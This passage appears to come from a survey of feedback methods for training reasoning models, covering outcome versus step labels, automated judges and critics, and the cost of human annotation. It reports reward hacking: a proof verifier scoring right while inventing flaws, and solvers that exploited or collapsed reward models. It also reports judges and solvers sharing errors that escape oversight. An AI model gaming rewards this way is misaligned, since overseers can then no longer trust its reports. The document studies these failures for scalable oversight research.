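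The counting argument applies here too, and it requires the same variety in the data. The researchers prove that when α is small enough, a reward model that labels every step correctly has the lowest expected loss. The proof assumes that no kind of correct step is overwhelmingly more common in bad solutions than in good ones. The delivery step would violate this assumption if it only ever appeared with a faulty tax step.

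A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on final answers using LCA scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the best alternative tested. That score is still low, and on the hardest set of problems the model located the first error in only 11 per cent of faulty solutions.

LCA did much better in a test with per-example flags, which recorded whether each solution contained any error. A reward model trained on 30,000 solutions labeled this way scored 64.3, close to one trained on step labels for the same solutions. On questions from 14 subjects, including law and health, flags led to a score of 46.0 and step labels to 49.5. The difference between 64.3 and 40.2 doesn't show how much flags improve on final answers, because the two scores come from different base models and training data.

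In TIPS, the method from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a language model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, so nobody scores the step labels. Careful checking should still become more common, because it leads to better predictions.

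Using only 3,200 solutions, TIPS raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. That is higher than the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but lower than the 87.9 of o1-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model. A related model gained 13.9 points when it wrote out its checking and 0.7 when it gave only labels. Training that model to solve maths problems instead barely changed its score, so better problem-solving doesn't explain the gain.

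Two annotators read 60 of the related model's assessments. In 47 of them, the model had correctly identified where the first error was or that there was none, and 38 of those 47 also had an accurate explanation. TIPS probably needs so few labels because the model can already check maths before training, and the outcome labels mainly teach it to do this more reliably.

### When outcomes point to the wrong place

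Both methods depend on bad steps leading to bad answers, but the two errors in the pens solution cancel out and leave a correct answer. From this one solution, strict elimination would clear both "12 × 3 = 32" and "a quarter of 32 is 5".

Such coincidences affect counting less if they are rare. In one test of LCA, the researchers replaced a fifth of the sound training solutions with faulty ones labelled as correct, and the ProcessBench score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. A fault that rarely changes the answer would still be missed, as it is when outcome labels train the solver.

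Solvers that correct themselves cause a similar problem, since a right answer may follow a real mistake and its repair. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, have their reward model estimate two probabilities for each step: that it breaks sound reasoning, and that it repairs faulty reasoning. The chance that the reasoning is sound after a step is then

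sound before × (1 − break) + faulty before × repair

Suppose the reasoning is certain to be sound at first. Step 2 has a 0.8 probability of breaking it, while step 3 cannot break sound reasoning and has a 0.5 probability of repairing broken reasoning. The chance of sound reasoning falls to 0.2 after step 2, then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after step 3. The outcome label trains only this final value, which depends on every earlier break and repair. The method still needs some step labels, and Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K. They also took outcome labels from a dataset filtered by an AI judge, which should remove some of the right answers reached through bad reasoning.

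The theory behind TIPS gives a more general limit. The amount of information about the steps in the model's written checking is at least

difficulty − prediction error − looseness

Difficulty, prediction error and looseness are all measured in bits. Difficulty is how uncertain the outcome is before the model writes out its checking. Prediction error is 0.47 bits if the model's final prediction is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Looseness is how uncertain the outcome would remain even if we knew which steps were right. With that prediction error, a difficulty of 1 bit and a looseness of 0, the checking must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits about the steps. If looseness is 0.6 bits instead, the lower limit falls below zero, so it doesn't guarantee that the checking contains any information about the steps.

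The link is weaker in agent tasks, where a run can fail because of an action the agent never took. On these tasks, TIPS raised the same 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent.

A model can also learn to predict outcomes without checking the steps properly. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with TIPS, its outcome predictions improved quickly, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. They suggest stopping training when the outcome predictions level off and the written checking starts to get shorter. An overseer can see both signs without step labels.

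## Can models supply the detailed feedback instead?

Labeling steps by hand is slow when the problems are hard. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in models' solutions to olympiad problems, which took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step. A developer who wants a million step labels therefore needs another source. One option is to learn about the steps from outcome labels, as TIPS and LCA do. Models can also supply the labels more directly, by finishing a solution many times from a given step or by acting as judge or critic.

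### Finishing the solution eight times

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) judges a step by whether it can still lead to the right answer. A language model continues the solution several times from that step, and a program checks each final answer. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that end correctly. Its hard label is "right" if at least one does, and "wrong" otherwise. This method requires a known answer to each problem but no human review of the steps.

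The table shows invented results for the first line of the pens question, with eight continuations each.

| First line | Continuations that reach 27 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 36 | 6 | 0.75 | Right |
| 12 × 3 = 32 | 2 (one notices the slip, one makes a second slip that cancels it) | 0.25 | Right |
| 12 × 3 = 36, continued by a model that always takes off 3 pounds instead of a quarter | 0 | 0 | Wrong |

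The hard label is wrong in the last two rows. An incorrect step is labeled correct because later lines fix the error, and a correct step is labeled incorrect because of a later mistake.

More continuations make the second mistake rarer but the first more common. If each continuation succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of K succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^K

Suppose 10 per cent of continuations from a wrong step still reach the correct answer. The hard label for that step will be "correct" 34 per cent of the time with four continuations and 57 per cent with eight. Now suppose 20 per cent of continuations from a correct step in a difficult problem reach the correct answer. The hard label for that step will be "wrong" 41 per cent of the time with four continuations and 17 per cent with eight.

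*Math-Shepherd* reports this trade-off in a check against 160 steps of school maths labelled by hand. The hard labels were 86 per cent accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more, because more wrong steps were marked as correct. Mistral-7B, a small language model, still reached 84.1 per cent on GSM8K when trained with step rewards based on these labels, compared with 81.8 per cent with an outcome reward model.

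### Filtering out the rescues

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind the step-by-step rubrics) found many more errors in sampled labels on harder problems. Across seven models used to write the continuations, hard labels matched the human ones in PRM800K on only 61 to 67 per cent of steps. Larger models didn't help. Labels from a general model with 14 billion parameters were 61 per cent accurate, compared with 65.5 per cent for a maths model with 1.5 billion. A stronger model may reach the right answer more often after a correct step, but it also does so more often after a wrong one.

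A reward model trained on sampled labels can score wrong steps highly and correct steps poorly. In one solution, it gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that factorised 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. In another, it gave 40.3 to a step that correctly converted 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10.

One part of their remedy uses a small language model to read the continuations that reached the right answer. If a continuation got there by correcting the step in question, it no longer counts as a success for that step. This raised agreement with the human labels to between 67 and 69 per cent, so about three labels in ten were still wrong.

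The second part targets the remaining errors, especially correct steps that sampling rejected. A reward model learns from the filtered labels and then scores every step. Where its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. After three rounds, with a smaller threshold each round, the reward model gave the base-3 step 89.1 and the 481 step 35.8.

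Filtering raised the reward model's ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3, and relabelling raised it to 57.4. The practical gain was smaller. When the final reward model chose among eight solutions to each problem, 75.9 per cent of its choices had the right answer, compared with 75.8 per cent for a majority vote. Relabelling can also replace a correct label with a wrong one when the reward model makes a confident mistake.

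### Human labels against model labels

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared human labels, sampled labels and labels from a model acting as judge by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read each solution and marked its steps. The last column shows how often the solution the reward model chose from eight had the right answer.

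| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampling | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Human labels were clearly best for learning to locate errors, even with less than a third as much data. The order is reversed in the last column, but the differences there are small and a majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2 per cent. That test also checks only final answers, so it doesn't penalise a reward model for accepting faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer. On ProcessBench solutions with right answers and faulty steps, the reward model trained on human labels found the first error 38.2 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for one trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels. Sampled labels therefore do worst on the faults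 that outcome labels miss, which makes sense because they come from final answers too.

Combining the two automatic methods worked much better. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the judge and the sampling agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40 per cent of the data, but a reward model trained on it was roughly as good as one trained on all of the judge's labels. With a larger dataset filtered in the same way, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 when trained on human labels. It also found 53.9 per cent of the errors in solutions that reached the right answer. Part of the advantage over human labels may come from the training solutions themselves, because Qwen models wrote these, whereas a model based on GPT-4 wrote those in PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset.

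*Hard2Verify* tests model judges on harder material. Its solutions come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Annotators counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or on a result the solution hadn't justified. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps caught. A judge that accepts every step therefore scores 50.

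| Judge | Balanced accuracy, each step | Balanced accuracy, first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 55.8 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 54.3 | 49.4 |

The process reward model in the third row is the larger version of the one trained on filtered labels. Its F1 score for locating the first error fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 here. Weak judges failed mainly by marking nearly every step as correct. Pandit and colleagues also report a second average of the same two shares. Together, the two averages imply that Llama accepted about 98 per cent of the correct steps, which would look excellent on its own, but caught only 10 per cent of the wrong ones.

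More recent models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, at least on some tasks. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and GPT-5.6-sol recorded which of 17 kinds of error occurred in 60 failed agent runs. The model agreed with the people 88.0 per cent of the time on average, and the two people agreed with each other 86.8 per cent of the time. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports 95.7 per cent agreement between people and a model on labels for scientific reasoning, compared with 92.6 per cent between people.

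These percentages overstate agreement, because most kinds of error are absent from most runs. Corrected for chance, agreement in *AlphaDiana* was only moderate, at 0.54 between the model and the people and 0.47 between the people themselves. A model's label can also match a person's and still be wrong if both overlook the same error.

### A critic that finds more bugs and invents some

A model can also write the critique. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to comment on code written by ChatGPT. They needed code with bugs in known places, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques they would rate highly.

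CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than contractors did working alone. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63 per cent of the time.

However, CriticGPT made more trivial complaints and invented more bugs than people did. One program was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly pointed out that the program checked only the start of the file's path, so a folder with a similar name would pass. It then exaggerated several minor issues. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones.

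Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them but added their own less often. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques people wrote alone. Raters preferred the joint critiques to unaided human ones 60 per cent of the time.

CriticGPT also found faults in ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, reviewers confirmed one serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24 per cent of reviews. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they found such a problem in 6 per cent. The comparison is biased towards CriticGPT because the 24 per cent excludes answers in which it found nothing wrong.

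The help did not extend to difficult problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming contest problem was correct, and an early critic didn't significantly improve their choices. The critic had one try at finding the bug, whereas the solver had needed many attempts to produce the correct solutions. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) adds that invented bugs sometimes led trainers to label answers wrongly, and that the work covered only errors that can be pointed out in one place.

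OpenAI later built a code reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run programs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, deliberately let it miss some bugs in order to reduce false alarms. They value a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a missed bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is worth making if it is more than 21 per cent likely to be correct. Nobody has to check each comment during training, so the threshold can be lower. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks in training, but warn that a model trained too hard to pass them may write overly cautious code.

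### Checking that the flaws exist

A model that judges proofs can give the right score but cite flaws that don't exist. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and then score it 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). At first, the verifier was rewarded only for matching an expert's score and following the required format. It could therefore earn full reward by correctly scoring a proof 0 while describing an imaginary flaw.

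They therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became

format × (1 − |its score − expert's score|) × meta-verifier's score

An invented flaw now reduces the reward even when the score is right. Multiplying the two scores removes the extra reward for lucky verdicts, as it did for judges of paired replies. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. However, the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier had been trained to get high scores from it.

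The solver learned from the verifier's scores and also had to assess its own proofs. The proof counted for 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment for 0.24. A solver with a fundamentally flawed proof received 0.24 if it described the flaws accurately and nothing if it claimed the proof was complete. Expert graders found that the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

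Human experts supplied less detail than the models, but their contribution was essential. They scored the initial proofs and rated the verifier's analyses using the researchers' criteria, but did not have to mark the faulty steps. In the last two rounds of training, the models labelled all the new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked the analyses that reported flaws. A proof got a low score only if enough analyses giving that score passed this check. It got full marks if the meta-verifier confirmed no flaws. The researchers either discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. Discarding a case saves an expert's time, but it may remove the proofs from which the verifier would have learned most.

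### Training without any labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither step labels nor known answers. They write a plus sign after each step that might be right and a minus sign after the first that might be wrong, then see how probable a language model finds those marks. Suppose a solution to the pens question contains only the first slip (12 × 3 = 32, a quarter of 32 is 8, 32 − 8 = 24). With invented probabilities, the possibilities are:

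| First wrong line | Marks | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | − | 0.70 |
| Line 2 | + − | 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| Line 3 | + + − | 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.014 |
| None | + + + | 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.27 |

The best guess is line 1. To get more reliable guesses, the method puts several marked solutions in a sequence, so the model judges each one using the earlier ones as examples. Training then rewards a process reward model for proposing error positions that make the whole sequence of marks probable.

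The marks can be consistent without being correct. The researchers found that the joint score could be very high when every solution had the same label, regardless of where the errors were, so they had to add a correction.

On the four parts of ProcessBench, the new reward model scored an average of 48.4, compared with 37.2 when the same language model judged each solution separately. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues got a higher score, 56.5, from human labels, but they started with a different model. When choosing among eight solutions, the new reward model averaged 60.1 per cent, and an otherwise identical one trained on human labels averaged 60.0. But all ten reward models in that comparison scored between 60.0 and 60.8, so the test could hardly have shown a difference.

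Its results in reinforcement learning are more surprising. The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome labels | 43.2 | 52.6 |
| Reward model trained on human step labels | 45.8 (before reward hacking) | Collapsed within 50 rounds |
| Reward model trained without labels | 47.3 | 54.3 |

Both solvers finished training on the unsupervised rewards without signs of reward hacking. A third solver, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually exploited both reward models. Gadetsky and colleagues don't know why the unsupervised one was harder to exploit. The results suggest that a reward model can help in training even if it often marks the wrong step. They don't show that it corrected the solvers' reasoning, because these benchmarks check only the answers.

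### What remains for the overseer

When models mark the steps, people spend more of their time writing criteria, checking samples and settling disputes. The criteria are important, since model critics in the repair experiments described earlier were useful only when they had the rubric. CriticGPT's contractors also had to plant bugs and reject false alarms, both of which require expertise.

The main danger is an error that the judge and the student share. Yang and colleagues warn that correlated errors become a greater risk as feedback relies less on independent evidence. DeepSeekMath-V2, for instance, used one model to write its final proofs and to check each one up to 64 times. If each check had an independent 5 per cent chance of catching a flaw, the flaw would survive all 64 only 4 per cent of the time. But if the model can't recognise the flaw at all, every check will miss it.

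OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer also use the same underlying model. The reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in model-written code. Trębacz and colleagues think this may mean model-written code is harder to check. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it can't show how many the writer and reviewer both miss.

If people settle only the cases on which two judges disagree, they may miss errors that both judges make. For example, if each judge mislabels the same 10 per cent of steps as right or wrong, the judges never disagree and people review none of those errors.

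| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges wrong | 1% | 8% |
| Judges disagree, so a person decides | 18% | 4% |
| Wrong labels left after that | 1% | 8% |

In the second case, the judges rarely disagree, so they appear more reliable and the overseer has far less work, but eight times as many wrong labels remain. To detect such errors, the overseer also has to check a random sample of the steps on which the judges agree. In a sample of 200, about 2 labels would be wrong in the first case and 17 in the second, which is easily enough to tell the two cases apart. Checking 200 steps as hard to label as those in *Hard2Verify* would take about 54 hours.

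## When is detailed feedback worth its cost?

Olympiad proofs are slow to label because the mathematics is hard. On easier material, more detailed feedback sometimes takes the overseer almost no extra time and sometimes takes six times as long.

### How long people take

Several studies timed people giving both coarse and detailed feedback. Wu and colleagues had workers either compare four answers to a question or mark the errors in one answer. CH-Wang and colleagues measured how much longer a comparison of two long answers takes when annotators also mark passages in both. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko had four people sort film reviews into positive and negative, with and without highlighting the phrases that justified their choice. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged chatbot replies and afterwards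 explained their judgements aloud.

*Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006) compares labelling a whole document by topic with judging whether a single word helps to identify the topic. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) makes a similar comparison. A judgement about a word is a simple concept label because it applies wherever the word appears.

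| Study | Coarse feedback | Detailed feedback | Detailed ÷ coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Compare four answers, about 6 minutes | Mark errors in one answer, about 6 minutes | 1.0 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Compare two answers, 419 seconds | Compare them and mark passages, 455 seconds | 1.09 |
| Zaidan and colleagues | Classify a review, 28 to 104 seconds | Classify it and highlight phrases | 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5 (one figure per person) |
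| *PERSONAJUDGE* | Judge a reply, 56 to 57 seconds | Judge it and explain aloud, 333 to 365 seconds | 5.8 to 6.5 |
| Raghavan and colleagues | Label a document, 14.3 seconds | Judge a word, 2.8 seconds | 0.20 |
| Settles | Label a document, 10.8 seconds | Judge a word, 3.2 seconds | 0.30 |

Some of these ratios favour one type of feedback. Wu and colleagues' workers took as long to mark errors in one answer as to compare four, but while marking errors they also wrote a corrected version of the answer. Writing an answer from scratch had taken an earlier team about 15 minutes. *PERSONAJUDGE* leaves long pauses out of the judgement times but counts the whole recording of the explanation, which probably inflates the ratio.

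Counting labels instead of minutes can also mislead. CH-Wang and colleagues got an average of 10.4 training pairs from each marked comparison, compared with one from a plain comparison, so each pair took 44 seconds instead of 419. They warn against making much of this difference, because some pairs may be more useful for training than others. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how people correct outlines in images, cites an experiment in which rounds of four clicks took less time than rounds of three.

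### Reading is most of the work

Detailed feedback adds little work when there is no answer key and the overseer has to read the reasoning anyway. Lightman and colleagues argued this for labels on the first faulty step, and Zaidan and colleagues' timings support it. All four of their annotators were faster, by 4 to 38 per cent, when they classified and highlighted a review at the same time than when they did the two jobs separately.

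We can write the relative cost of a detailed label as

c = (time to read and judge + time to mark) ÷ time to give an outcome label

CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators needed 419 seconds to read and judge two answers and another 36 to mark them, so c was 455 ÷ 419, or 1.09. If an answer key had let them give the outcome label in five seconds, the marking would still have required a full reading, and c would have been 455 ÷ 5, or 91. If a program checks the answers, as it can for most MATH problems, the outcome label takes almost no annotator time and c has no upper limit.

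Highlighting phrases in the film reviews doubled the time most annotators needed, because they marked 5 to 11 phrases for every yes-or-no label. Zaidan and colleagues consider this close to the worst case. They expect highlighting to add less time when the label is hard to decide and has only one or two reasons behind it.

### What annotation costs in money

Wages don't affect c if the same person could give either kind of feedback. Wu and colleagues paid $1.65 per question for both tasks, or $16.50 an hour. But detailed feedback may need an expert where coarse feedback doesn't. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 3,069 judgements of legal work. Each judgement took about 5 minutes and cost the equivalent of $16. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour. If someone earning $16.50 an hour can tell which of two answers is better, but only a lawyer at $125 an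 hour can mark the fault, c rises from 1.09 to 8.3.

Models are usually cheaper than people. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled TikTok comments as hateful or not for 8.3 cents each, while GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. But large models can cost much more. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates up to 36 cents per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, not far below the 41 pence that three crowdworkers' labels cost. Labelling steps by sampling also multiplies the computation. In *Athena* (2025), the number of extra solutions is the number of continuations per step times the number of steps, so labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires generating 80 extra solutions.

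Detailed labels also need more checking. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate annotators and accepted 21. They later removed four of those for disagreeing too often with the others, and discarded about 20 per cent of the step labels. If cleaning removes 20 per cent of the detailed labels and none of the outcome labels, c has to be divided by 0.8. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels and trained on about 800,000, after excluding the quality-control questions and the solutions that labellers couldn't finish.

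Some kinds of detailed feedback are hard to request clearly. Uesato and colleagues first wanted annotators to correct the faulty step as well as mark it, but dropped the correction task because they couldn't explain it precisely enough. Annotators tended to write steps from the reference solution even when the model had taken a different valid route. The researchers also had no easy way to measure whether two corrections agreed.

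Written reasons can make labels easier to check. For *OSReward* (2026), three people judged each run of a computer-using agent and had to write down their reasons. This requirement discouraged snap judgements, and senior reviewers could consult the reasons when the three disagreed. The whole process took roughly 800 hours.

### A break-even rule

Whether detailed feedback is worthwhile depends on two more quantities. Let p be the share of failures that the overseer can locate, and let g be how much a detailed label corrects the model on a located failure, relative to an outcome label on the same failure. Suppose for now that a detailed label has no corrective effect on failures the overseer can't locate.

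The time needed for N outcome labels buys N ÷ c detailed labels. Together these bring (N ÷ c) × p × g units of correction, against N units from the outcome labels, so detailed feedback wins when

p × g > c

Suppose the overseer can locate half of the failures. With c = 1.09, a detailed label has to correct more than 2.18 times as much as an outcome label. With c = 5, it has to correct more than 10 times as much. (The values of p and g here are illustrative.)

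If few failures can be traced to a specific point, detailed feedback may not be worth even a little extra time. Only about one in nine of Naagarajan and Streif's failed agent runs contained an action that made success impossible. If locating a fault means finding such an action, p is 0.11, and g has to exceed 9.8 for detailed feedback to be worthwhile, even when marking takes only 9 per cent longer.

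The rule is too harsh on detailed labels that include an outcome label. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators still chose the better answer, so developers could have used that choice where the marks were no help. If an unlocated failure gets the same correction as it would from an outcome label, the rule becomes

(p × g) + (1 − p) > c

With the fallback and p = 0.5, g has to exceed only 1.18 when c is 1.09, but still 9 when c is 5, so the fallback matters most when c is low.

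An overseer can estimate p from a small pilot. If they locate 25 of 50 failures, the estimate is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.07. Measuring g is harder because it requires training the model both ways. CH-Wang and colleagues did this, and their marked and rewritten answers raised the model's human-judged Elo rating about three times as much as ranked pairs did. This ratio is a rough estimate of p × g and is well above 1.09, although Elo ratings don't measure the number of faults and the rewriting may explain much of the gain.

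### What the same time buys

Three older studies of text classifiers allow a more direct comparison because they report accuracy for different amounts of both kinds of feedback. We can combine these results with the annotation times to compare the accuracy an overseer gets from each kind for the same effort.

Zaidan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on film reviews. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review without it and required the classifier to be less confident about the copy. Accuracy was 89.3 per cent with 800 highlighted reviews and 88.5 per cent with 1,600 reviews without highlights. If highlighting doubles the annotation time, both sets take equally long to produce, so highlighting is slightly better. Highlighting only half of the 800 reviews gave 89.2 per cent in about three-quarters of the time. These are small differences on a test of 200 reviews, and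 one of the researchers did the highlighting. The annotator who took 4.5 times as long with highlights could have labelled 3,600 reviews without them in the time needed to label and highlight 800.

In Raghavan and colleagues' study, labelling a word took a fifth as long as labelling a document, but it was not always the better use of time. Each round of feedback covered one document and up to ten words. At their average labelling times, seven rounds would take at most 298 seconds, and labelling 22 documents without any words would take 315. The 22 documents alone gave F1 scores 0.03 to 0.11 higher than seven rounds with words in four of five categories. In the fifth, news about Hurricane Mitch, seven rounds with words scored 0.60, compared with 0.08 for the documents alone. Words like "hurricane" and "Mitch" nearly define that topic, but no single word comes as close to defining company earnings.

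Annotators also run out of useful concepts to label. Raghavan and colleagues saw little benefit from word labels after about ten rounds. Settles gave five people six minutes to label words or documents as they liked. They mostly labelled words for the first three minutes, then moved on to documents.

*Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) got much more from each piece of feedback. Annotators labelled a sentence and explained their label. For example, they might say that two people are married because "her husband" appears within three words of the second name. A program turned each explanation into a rule, discarded rules that contradicted the annotator's label, and applied the rest to thousands of unlabelled sentences. A classifier then learned from these new labels, even though many of them were wrong.

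The table shows F1 scores. If an explanation takes twice as long as a label, as highlighting did for most of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators, 30 explanations take as long as 60 labels.

| What the classifier looked for | 30 explanations | 60 labels | Labels needed to match the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples in the news | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
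| Enzymes that act on proteins | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150 to 300 |

These savings are smaller than they appear. The researchers chose the settings for every classifier using 773 to 2,796 labelled examples, which an overseer starting from scratch wouldn't have. The explanations about chemicals were also translations of rules from an earlier publication. Still, 30 sentences of explanation improved the married-couples classifier more than 3,000 labels did, and the obvious reason is that each rule applies to many examples.

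### Adding reach and error to the rule

Let R be the number of cases a detailed label changes for every case an outcome label changes, and e the share of detailed labels that are wrong. If a wrong label does as much harm as a right one does good, the rule becomes

p × g × R × (1 − 2e) > c

With c = 5, p = 0.5 and e = 0.1, g × R has to exceed 12.5. A critique that changes only as many cases as an outcome label must correct each case more than 12.5 times as much. If the critique becomes a rule for 100 times as many cases, g only has to exceed 0.125. Applying a critique to more cases can therefore make up for its high cost much more easily than making it more precise about one case.

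Outcome labels can be wrong too, especially when people choose between two long answers. If a fifth of them are wrong, their value falls to 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 of what it was, and g × R has to exceed only 7.5 for detailed feedback to be worthwhile.

The formula treats errors as independent, but a mistake in a label that applies to many cases affects all of them. A participant in Raghavan and colleagues' study marked "ct" as irrelevant to company earnings because they didn't know it stood for cents. One of Settles's users found words about university courses easiest to label, gave 71 per cent of their word labels to that category, and ended up with a classifier biased towards it.

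The next table compares the five kinds of feedback, again with a separate row for step labels. "Reach" means the cases that the feedback itself refers to. Training a reward model can extend any kind of feedback to more cases.

| Kind | Cost | Coverage | Reach | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | Almost nothing with an answer key or a test, 1 to 7 minutes for chatbot replies and long answers without one | Wrong or worse outputs | One case | Approves a right answer with bad reasoning |
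| Per-example flag | Seconds for an image, a full reading for written reasoning | Any fault the overseer notices, even without a location | One case | Trusts a saliency map that misrepresents the model |
| Step label | Little more than an outcome label if there is no key, up to 16 minutes a step for olympiad proofs | Faults in a written step, including those behind right answers | One case | Misses subtle mistakes, or marks where an error shows instead of where it began |
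| Span annotation | From 9 per cent more than a comparison to double the time of a simple label or more | Faults in a passage, or reliance on the wrong part of the input | One case | Leaves other faulty passages unmarked |
| Concept label | About 3 seconds for a word, longer for a feature inside a model | Recurring cues that someone can name | Every case with the concept | Removes evidence the model needed |
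| Written critique | About 5 minutes on top of a judgement | Any fault the overseer can put into words | One case, or many if it becomes a rule | Overlooks the fault that matters, or invents one |

### Splitting the budget

An overseer can use different kinds of feedback for different answers. Suppose they have 20 hours, judging an answer takes one minute, and explaining what is wrong takes five more. The judging and explaining times are close to those in *PERSONAJUDGE*. Suppose also that a quarter of the answers are failures, and the overseer can locate the fault in half of those. An outcome label on a failure and an explanation that doesn't locate the fault each provide one unit of correction, while an explanation that locates the fault provides g units.

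| Plan | Answers judged | Failures found | Failures explained | Correction if g = 5 | Correction if g = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 1,200 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Judge and explain every answer | 200 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 400 |
| Judge 600 answers, explain 120 of them | 600 | 150 | 90 | 330 | 780 |

In the mixed plan, the overseer spends ten hours judging and ten explaining, and 90 of the 120 explanations go to failures. This plan beats judging alone once g exceeds about 4.3, whereas explaining every answer beats it only when g exceeds 11. The mixed plan's threshold is lower because the overseer first uses one-minute judgements to find the failures, and so avoids spending three-quarters of the explaining time on correct answers.

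The other 30 explanations are for a random sample of right answers, to look for bad reasoning that the outcome labels miss. The table does not count any benefit from these explanations. If one right answer in ten has bad reasoning, and the overseer can recognise it, they have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one case in a sample of 30.

The overseer also has to choose which 90 of the 150 failures to explain. The best candidates are probably those where the model, or the reward model scoring it, was most confident in the wrong answer. An outcome label may be enough to move a model away from an answer it gave with low confidence. A confident wrong answer shows that the model has an error its confidence doesn't reflect, and Lightman and colleagues labelled convincing wrong solutions for this reason.

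If a program can check the answers, the overseer no longer has to spend the first ten hours judging them, and nearly all of the overseer's time can go into detailed feedback. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar division of work, with a model as the annotator. In one experiment, the annotator examined only the agent's failed runs, and requests to it fell from about 116 per training step to 14 as the agent improved.

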